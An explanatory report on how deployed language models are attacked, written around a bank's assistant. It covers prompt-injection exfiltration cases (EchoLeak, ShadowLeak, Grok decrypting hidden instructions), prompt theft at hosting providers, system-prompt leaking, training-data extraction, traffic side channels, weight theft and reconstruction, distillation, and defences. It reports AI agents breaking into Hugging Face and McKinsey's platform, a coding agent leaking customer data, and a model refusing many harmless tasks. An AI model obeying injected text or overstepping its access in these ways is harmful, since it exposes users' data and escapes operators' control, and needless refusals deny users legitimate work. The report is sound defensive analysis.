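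Skills carry both kinds of risk. Their written instructions can mislead the agent as an injection would, even though the user installed them on purpose. Any programs they include can do whatever the agent's permissions allow. A supplier may also change a tool or skill after a company has checked it, as PromptArmor found with connectors.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as OpenAI's models, which had come from a test of hacking ability. They got in through a malicious dataset that made the servers processing it run the agents' code. An intruder able to alter popular models on the site could reach everyone who later downloaded them, so the break-in could have been far more serious than a single fake model.

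Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises a fuller later account. The agents opened five customers' datasets and a store of 136 keys. They also obtained permission to change some material, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to the software it distributes. These findings depend on the records that investigators examined, but they are fairly specific, and the company had reason to investigate thoroughly.

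### What a buyer can check

A buyer can start by checking a file's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who has handled it. Checking the account name would have exposed the fake OpenAI model but not the malicious LiteLLM versions, which the attackers published from the maintainer's own account. However, *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) notes that neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers publish their source code. An automatic check for a matching release could have blocked both.

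A developer can also attach a cryptographic *signature* to a file. The buyer's computer can then confirm that someone with the developer's secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A signature gives good protection against tampering on a download site, but not against a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it, or against a thief who has stolen the key.

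Some precautions against malicious code take little effort. A buyer can choose model files in a format that stores only numbers, scan everything else for malware and refuse to run programs that come with a model. Waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM, but delaying an update that fixes a known weakness leaves that weakness open for longer.

Backdoors in the weights are harder to rule out. A bank that downloads its model can run a scanner like Microsoft's, but a bank that rents one has no access to the weights and has to ask what checks the developer has run. Even a clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose one in a hundred downloadable models had a backdoor of the simple kind in Microsoft's main test. If the scanner detected them at the rate found in that test and raised no false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance that a particular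 model had a backdoor to about 1 in 800. If the backdoors were of a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance would still be 1 in 100.

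## What private information can attackers get out of a deployed model?

A model can leak private information even if nobody has tampered with it. The bank's assistant reads customers' messages, emails and account records, and it follows instructions that the bank would rather keep private. Its weights retain some of its training text. Its answers also travel over networks whose operators can measure the encrypted traffic, even though they can't decrypt it.

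### Data in connected accounts

An agent can leak private data when it has access to that data, reads text that an outsider may have written, and has some way to send information out. Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can use the text to give the agent instructions to find private data and send it out, which is called indirect prompt injection. This kind of theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing. For example, an agent with no way to send information out can find a secret but can't deliver it to the attacker, though it might still do other damage, such as deleting files.

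The bank's assistant has all three. It looks up accounts, reads invoices from outside and prepares payments, each with a short reference that the recipient can read. An instruction injected through an invoice could make the assistant put a customer's balance in that reference, and a clerk who checks only names and amounts would miss it.

It is easy to overlook the ways a deployed model can send data out. In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's work email and files. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, the attacker only had to email the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents and followed the instructions in the email. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's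 software automatically tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything, and this sent the address and the details in it to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack. A classifier looked for injections but missed the email, which read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from other addresses on request.

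Microsoft fixed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the flaw, and reported no known use against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection that stole data from an AI system in commercial use. That claim seems too strong, because the only people known to have used EchoLeak were researchers, and *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which a malicious email got Copilot to search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The earlier attack required the user to click that link, a step EchoLeak removed.

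Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it. There is no public evidence that criminals used it.

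xAI's assistant, Grok, had a similar flaw. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how an ordinary request to summarise a web page could give the user's chat history to whoever wrote the page. The page contained encrypted instructions together with the key. A filter that only reads text can't interpret them, but Grok can run small programs, so it decrypted them itself. The instructions then reached the model as the output of its own program, which it treated as more trustworthy than text from a web page. They got Grok to send the user's chats to an address the attacker controlled, without a click or a warning.

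Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, told xAI about the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on August 19. It published its account the next day but withheld the working attack text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data, and mentioned no victims. The lack of reported victims is less reassuring than for EchoLeak, because Microsoft fixed that flaw before the public learned of it. Criminals could read about the Grok flaw while the attack still worked, though they would have had to write the attack text themselves.

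### Text held by the companies that run the model

Private text can also leak without anyone tricking the model. To answer a customer, the bank's harness sends the customer's message and account details to the company that runs the model. If the bank uses a *router* such as OpenRouter, which takes requests through one API and passes them to many hosting companies, the text may go through several companies' systems, and each company can read all of it.

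The cybersecurity company Dragos tested whether anyone was doing so. Its researchers planted secrets in about two million prompts, which they sent to widely used AI services between July and November 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The secrets were web links and access keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one prompt and nowhere else, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. Dragos could match each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

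Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest theft in the most detail. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider, including about two hundred keys, and began testing some of the keys within hours. Because the provider had rejected some of those requests before any model ran, Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though nobody has publicly confirmed this.

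In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a *zero data retention* setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the text after answering. That setting can't stop an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. The same companies were also handling real customers' requests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too. That inference is reasonable because Dragos's prompts went through the same systems, but there is no public count of the customers affected.

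On a marketplace where anyone can resell access to models, some sellers collected customers' prompts without breaking in, by offering the lowest prices and turning on logging. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the researchers' test servers. The same person tried a key that had reached the marketplace through a router, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers.

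Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. It also fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy.

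The Chinese developer MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's announcement on November 24. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. It said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Dragos hasn't named the laboratory it studied, so MiniMax may be explaining a different case. Automatic monitoring would explain why a laboratory's systems fetched links, but not why someone pasted one into a chat. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

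The experiment gives strong evidence about where some of the leaks happened, because a key that Dragos sent only once, to one provider, must have leaked at that provider or somewhere on the way to it. A fetched link is weaker evidence of theft, because security software often opens links automatically. The experiment can't show how many providers leak, since a thief who read the prompts without touching the planted secrets would have gone unnoticed. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found a system it couldn't identify on several hundred of them, so a customer may not be able to tell which companies receive its text.

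OpenRouter dropped three providers and notified customers who might be affected, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one a provider's connection for a particular model), some as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three dropped providers are the three that attackers broke into.

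*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports the hosting company's account of the leak. Together AI had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly from four days in June and July, and an AI programming agent then published a credential for the private store that held them. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five credentials that security researchers had planted. Because the leak came from a copy made for testing, protecting the servers that run the models would not have prevented it.

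Other hosting companies reported break-ins the same month. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into one of the company's servers on November 8 through a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running models. The intruder could have watched users' requests, including those sent in the company's confidential mode, and took account details for about 100 users. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI, which many Notion users had probably never heard of, exposed conversations with the note-taking app's assistant.

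### The developer's instructions

A system prompt is hard to keep secret because it is part of the text the model works from. Developers can tell the model not to reveal the prompt, but a user may still find a request that gets the model to repeat, translate or summarise it. Researchers had described this attack, called *prompt leaking*, by 2022. A filter can block answers that contain the prompt's exact wording, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

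Leaking a system prompt often does little harm by itself, since much of the prompt only describes the assistant's job. The leak is more serious if a programmer has put a password in the prompt. It also helps attackers who rehearse on a copy of the assistant. The thief who copied the bank's assistant had to guess its instructions, and could use the real ones if the prompt leaked.

Instructions can also leak from wherever a company stores them. The security vendor Akto describes a breach in early 2026 of Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. An AI agent used an SQL injection and an API that didn't require a login to get in within two hours. The breach exposed 46.5 million chat messages and 95 configurations, which included the models' instructions and restrictions. The instructions were in the same database as the chats, and Akto says a single command could have rewritten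 them for 40,000 consultants. Training a model never to reveal its system prompt wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the attack reached the instructions through the database.

### Training data

Models mostly learn general patterns from their training text, but they also learn some passages word for word, which researchers call *memorisation*. Each time a passage appears in the training data, training adjusts the weights to make each word in it slightly more likely to follow the words before it. After enough copies, the model's most likely continuation of the passage's opening is the rest of the passage. An attacker can then try to *extract* the passage by prompting the model with its opening. *Memorization* (2025) cites earlier findings that models memorise more as they get larger and as the training data contains more copies of a text. A longer opening also makes extraction more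 likely to work.

Training a model to act as a chatbot makes it less likely to continue a text in this way, but doesn't remove memorized text from its weights. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a repetitive request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained real people's contact details.

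Later safeguards haven't ended the problem. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) tested four commercial models and measured how much of each book they reproduced nearly word for word. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak, after which Claude produced some entire books almost verbatim, with up to 95.8% of a book extracted. Developers have since replaced these models, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

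This is better evidence of a copyright problem than of a danger to private records. The web contains many copies and quotations of a famous novel, but perhaps only one copy of somebody's email. *Memorization* found that popular books were easier to extract from Llama models, and that books probably missing from the training data had very low extraction rates. Unlike Ahmed, an attacker looking for an unknown phone number has no original to check the answer against, and models can invent convincing numbers.

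The risk is probably higher for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records. If the bank trained its assistant on several passes through customers' emails, anyone able to use the assistant could try to extract them, even if the assistant had no access to the inbox. The bank can avoid this by leaving the emails out of the training data and letting the assistant look up only the current customer's records when it needs them.

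### Encrypted traffic

A conversation with a chatbot normally travels over the internet in encrypted form. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can record the traffic but can't read it. They can still see how much data passes and when, because the usual encryption hides the content of a message but hardly changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

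This matters for chatbots because most of them *stream* their answers, sending one or a few tokens at a time as the model generates them. A long word makes a larger packet than a short one. Answers to similar questions tend to contain similar phrases, so they tend to produce similar sequences of packet sizes and pauses.

McDonald and Bar Or (*Whisper Leak*, 2025) tested whether an observer could recognise a conversation's topic from these sequences. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to tell the money-laundering conversations from the rest, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations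 it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because Google and Amazon sent tokens in larger groups.

A government looking for a rare topic would have a harder task. If one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that on 17 models an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. But they tested this on fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions per model. A classifier that made no mistakes on that many could still have a true error rate of two or three in 10,000, and false alarms would then outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. The experiment also covered only one topic. However,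 the classifiers improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than the researchers did.

Even a wrong guess could endanger someone in a country that punishes people for discussing certain subjects. The danger is smaller for the bank's customers, though an observer might learn that someone had asked about debt or reported a fraud.

One earlier attack used the sizes of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible versions of a chatbot's answers. Another exploited a shortcut in which a provider saves its work on one user's prompt and reuses it for similar prompts. Reuse makes the later answer come back faster, so an attacker using the same server could send guesses and time the responses to learn what other people had asked.

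McDonald and Bar Or told providers about Whisper Leak before publishing and worked with some of them on initial countermeasures. They tested adding random padding to each packet, sending tokens in groups, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Padding and extra packets use more bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the answer appear in bursts. Sending each answer all at once would hide the sequence of packet sizes, but the user would have to wait for the whole answer and an observer could still estimate its length.

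## How can the model itself be stolen or copied, and what does a copy give an attacker?

The most valuable secret in the bank's assistant is the file of weights that training produces, and it belongs to the company that trained the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a copy, an attacker needs only computers and a description of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

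Attackers can also copy a model without taking the file. They can calculate some of its weights from its replies, which recovers part of the original model, or use distillation, which trains a different model on its answers to imitate it.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A way into the developer's systems, or a helpful insider | The model itself |
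| Reconstruction through the API | An account on a service that reveals enough about token probabilities | A small part of the weights and some facts about the model's design |
| Distillation | Many answers, and another model to train on them | A different model with some of the same abilities |

### Protecting the weights

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, including guessed passwords, bribed staff and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of them against other organisations. Blocking one route well doesn't make up for leaving another open, so excellent network security won't help if there is a less secure copy somewhere else. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers' laptops sometimes hold weights, though developers will probably move the weights into data centres.

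RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack in bulk without choosing a target | Login with more than a password, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
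| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

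The limit on outgoing data works because a leading model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost twelve days to copy one terabyte, and the company might notice in that time. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Customers need to use a deployed model over the internet, and RAND didn't think standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. Since then, an essay from IFP, a US policy institute, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has made a first attempt to set out detailed requirements.

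The levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What developers say about their own security

In 2025 leading developers said little about which attackers they could stop. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of their claims, reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2. The reviewer found this believable but thought SL2 was too weak for the models DeepMind had by then. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and the reviewer guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. xAI said its standards were good enough to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical information about its models.

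Anthropic set itself a security standard, but shortly before it took effect, the company removed the requirement to protect against some insiders. A reviewer presumed that Anthropic couldn't have met the earlier version, and objected that many attackers can hack an insider. If so, the exclusion also leaves a gap for outsiders who take over an employee's account or computer.

OpenAI gave more detail in 2026 when it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the top of its scale. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, but doesn't name a RAND level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts leading developers broadly at SL3. It also mentions reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access given to a contractor. Using a model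 is very different from holding its weights, but the reported route is relevant because SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers too.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these claims, and developers have good reason to keep the details private, since publishing them would help a thief. It seems safe to conclude only that no leading developer has shown it could stop a determined state.

### Does cheap automated hacking change the estimate?

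RAND bases its levels on the assumption that attackers with more money and expertise can do more. One reason a crime syndicate can't normally match a leading state is that it can't hire enough skilled people. If an AI model can supply some of that skill cheaply, a level designed to stop syndicates may no longer do so.

The UK AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The models had to break in without human help.

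| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute spent five months building the test network with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike an earlier test network, it had no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

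Several conditions made the task easier than a real theft. The institute turned off the safeguards that normally limit how much OpenAI's models help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended, so they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold, though without login details. But the models had no internet access. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

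The test therefore doesn't show that an attacker could steal a leading developer's weights for $168. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical run, and a thief would still have to get terabytes of data out. Tests on real software and hardware also suggest that models' hacking ability is limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the hardest class.

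The low cost still matters because an attacker can afford more attempts. RAND's feasibility estimates describe a single operation, and RAND notes that an attacker who runs many operations is more likely to succeed at least once. At the median cost, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs. An attacker could spread these over a developer's suppliers and contractors, so each would see only a few.

Many real networks are also easier targets than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target.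 A company that cleans up only part of a break-in could make the next attack easier.

As late as September 2026, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes that companies were issuing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November 24, the National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploited were new. So far, AI seems to be making ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent, which should most worry companies with gaps in their basic security. A developer at SL2 or SL3 should probably also assume that criminals can now do more than RAND expected in 2024. The test provides much less evidence about SL4 and SL5, since states could already afford skilled people.

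### Reconstructing part of a model from its replies

In 2024 researchers showed that an ordinary customer could recover some of a commercial model's weights without breaking in. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of the model's calculation. For a prompt *p*, a model first produces a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*(*p*). It then multiplies the list by a table of weights, *W*, to give a score to each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

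scores = *W* × *g*(*p*)

The model turns these scores into probabilities, which the software uses to choose the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list. In the LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues use as an example, the vocabulary size *l* is 32,000 and the list length *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192.

This difference in size reveals *h*. In a tiny model with two internal numbers and three tokens, every set of three scores is a mixture of the same two columns of *W*. After two sufficiently different prompts, an attacker can reproduce the scores for any further prompt by mixing the first two sets, and can conclude that *h* is 2. The same thing happens in a real model after a few thousand prompts. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, the scores stopped containing anything new after about 2,048 prompts, and its true *h* is 2,048.

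The attacker can recover the table *W* from the same scores, but only in a scrambled form, *W* × *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* table of numbers. Different combinations of *W* and *g*(*p*) can give identical scores, so the attacker can't tell from the scores alone which one the model uses.

Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of a few other tokens at a time so that the service would show their probabilities, then corrected for the increase.

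"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The attack also found the hidden dimension, *h*, of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both values. The researchers did not extract the full final layer of either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

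The final layer is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it would contain about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. That layer might help with other attacks, and the value of *h* gives competitors a clue to the model's total size.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing customers' ability to adjust token scores would have stopped it, but customers had legitimate uses for that feature, such as restricting what a model could write. Carlini and colleagues suggested a milder change that would make the attack about ten times as expensive: letting customers adjust token scores or see token probabilities, but not both in the same request. Another group independently found the same weakness at about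 the same time, so the companies could not have counted on it staying secret.

### Training a rival on a model's answers

Carlini and colleagues aimed for *fidelity*, meaning that a copy behaves like the original on every input. An attacker who uses distillation aims only for similar performance on chosen tasks, such as programming. The new model has its own weights and may be poor at anything the attacker's questions didn't cover.

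Of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. MiniMax and Moonshot focused on programming and tool use, and DeepSeek on step-by-step reasoning. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest, could have been useful, because fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training a model from scratch.

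Anthropic competes with all three companies, and it produced the counts itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) notes that the accusation came amid growing concern in the US about Chinese companies gaining an unfair advantage. Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, but the counts don't measure how much those requests improved the rivals' models.

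Distillation is hard to prevent because the attacker needs only the model's outputs, which the developer sells. One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. But an attacker with 24,000 accounts can stay under a fairly strict limit on each, so the developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together.

### What the attacker gains

An attacker with the weights can rehearse in private as often as they like, and failures cost only computing time.

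The weights also let the attacker calculate which changes to an input would help. During training, a developer keeps the input *x* and the desired answer *y* fixed, and adjusts the weights *θ* to make the answer more likely:

*p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*)

An attacker can instead keep the weights *θ* and the answer *y* fixed and adjust the input *x*. Much the same mathematics shows which changes to the input would make a forbidden answer more likely, whereas a customer using the API has to guess at changes and check the replies. Researchers used this method to find the strings of characters that jailbroke several models in 2023. If the attacker's copy is exact, the resulting text should also work on the original model, unless the deployment's instructions or filters block it. A distilled copy is less reliable because its weights are different.

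Most of a model's safeguards don't survive theft. Filters are separate programs that a thief can leave out, so a stolen copy of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would run without Anthropic's misuse filters. The refusals that a developer trains into the weights come with the copy, but the thief can remove them with further training. A thief who did this to a stolen model like GPT-6.2 Astra could get something close to the version that broke into Zero Energy.

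Finally, the developer can't take a copy back. If someone finds a serious jailbreak in a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter the same day or close the service. It can't do either with a copy on someone else's computer. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked less than a year later. RAND counts at least one of these leaks as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

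Legal action may have some effect on very large models. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a demand to take them down has a better chance of working. Legal action would have little effect on a state with its own data centres.

A stolen model loses some value over time, because the thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements and openly available models catch up. The Decoder reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading ones on The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network from the AI Security Institute. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, then by about mid-2027 anyone could download a model able to break into it. But the institute warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

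### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers don't need to steal a copy. Anyone can practise attacking the model in private, use the weights to calculate attacks, and train away its refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

Open models can also be cheap to run. The Decoder reports that one long hacking test cost the AI Security Institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The National Cyber Security Centre attributes part of the fall in attackers' costs to "cheap, capable open models" and to illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

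There are good security arguments for openness too. NTIA notes that an organisation can use an open model without sharing its data with the developer, which is especially important in healthcare and finance. If the bank ran such a model on its own servers, customers' messages wouldn't pass through the routers and hosting companies where Dragos found thieves copying prompts. The bank could scan the weights for backdoors and keep using a version it had tested, even if the developer released a new one. Independent researchers could also study the model's internal activity, which they usually can't do through an API.

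The bank would have to protect its own servers, and might do this less well than a large provider. A thief who knew which model the bank used could develop a malicious invoice using an exact copy. The bank could fine-tune its model privately so that the copy no longer matched exactly, but this would give only partial protection because many attacks transfer between models.

An open model can therefore improve the bank's confidentiality while making its assistant's integrity harder to protect. The wider risk depends more on what the model can do. Criminals gain very little from a published model that can only summarise invoices, but publishing one that can break into a hardened network gives that ability to everyone who can afford to run it.

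## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A bank that rents its model gets some defences from the developer, such as the model's training, and has to build others itself. Almost all of these defences make the assistant less useful, because they usually also block some legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

### Training the model to resist

When a developer trains a model against known jailbreaks and prompt injections, every company that uses the model benefits without doing anything. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

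Newer models also resist older injections much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 injection tests on five models, each working as a small team of agents. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that stronger attacks designed for GPT-5.5 might still succeed against it. The attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much weaker model, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too unreliable to carry out an attacker's instructions.

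Caution can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. In the same benchmark, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the test environment, which other researchers had built to study prompt injection, triggered refusals because it looked suspicious. If so, real users would see fewer refusals.

A company can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, which costs almost nothing. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without its extra filters, on plainly harmful requests. The model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of them with no system prompt and to 99.5% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own app. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The harmful requests were direct rather than jailbreaks, and an attacker can try to argue a model out of its instructions.

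### Checking what the model reads

A classifier can inspect each email, web page or tool result before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic calls its version *prompt injection probes*. Gray Swan tested them against the stronger version of its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 programming scenarios as before.

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but Shade still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once, compared with 38 without the probes. In a scenario of average difficulty, an attacker needs about two attempts on average without the probes and about eight with them, both far fewer than the 200 that Shade made at each scenario.

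| Model | Fall in successful attempts | Attempts that still succeeded | Scenarios still broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 80% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 61% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 19% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 7% | 37.51% | 40 of 40 |

The probes helped Sonnet 5 surprisingly little, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. Perhaps the attacks that worked on it looked less like instructions, which would make them harder for a classifier to spot.

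With the same probes in place, the earlier, weaker Shade broke 18 scenarios on Fable 5.1 instead of 31. The probes are therefore a reasonable defence against an attacker with limited skill or few attempts, but a poor one against a skilled attacker who can keep trying. They also reveal that somebody is attacking, so a bank could block the sender after the first alarm, whereas Shade faced no penalty when a probe caught it.

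A bank should check whether it would get these probes. In mid-2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared developers' published tests and pointed out that Anthropic's best results came from its own products. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.8 through the API got the model without those products' safeguards. They could add filters such as Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier with a program that audits the agent. On a public benchmark of 97 tasks, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the defence would probably succeed more often.

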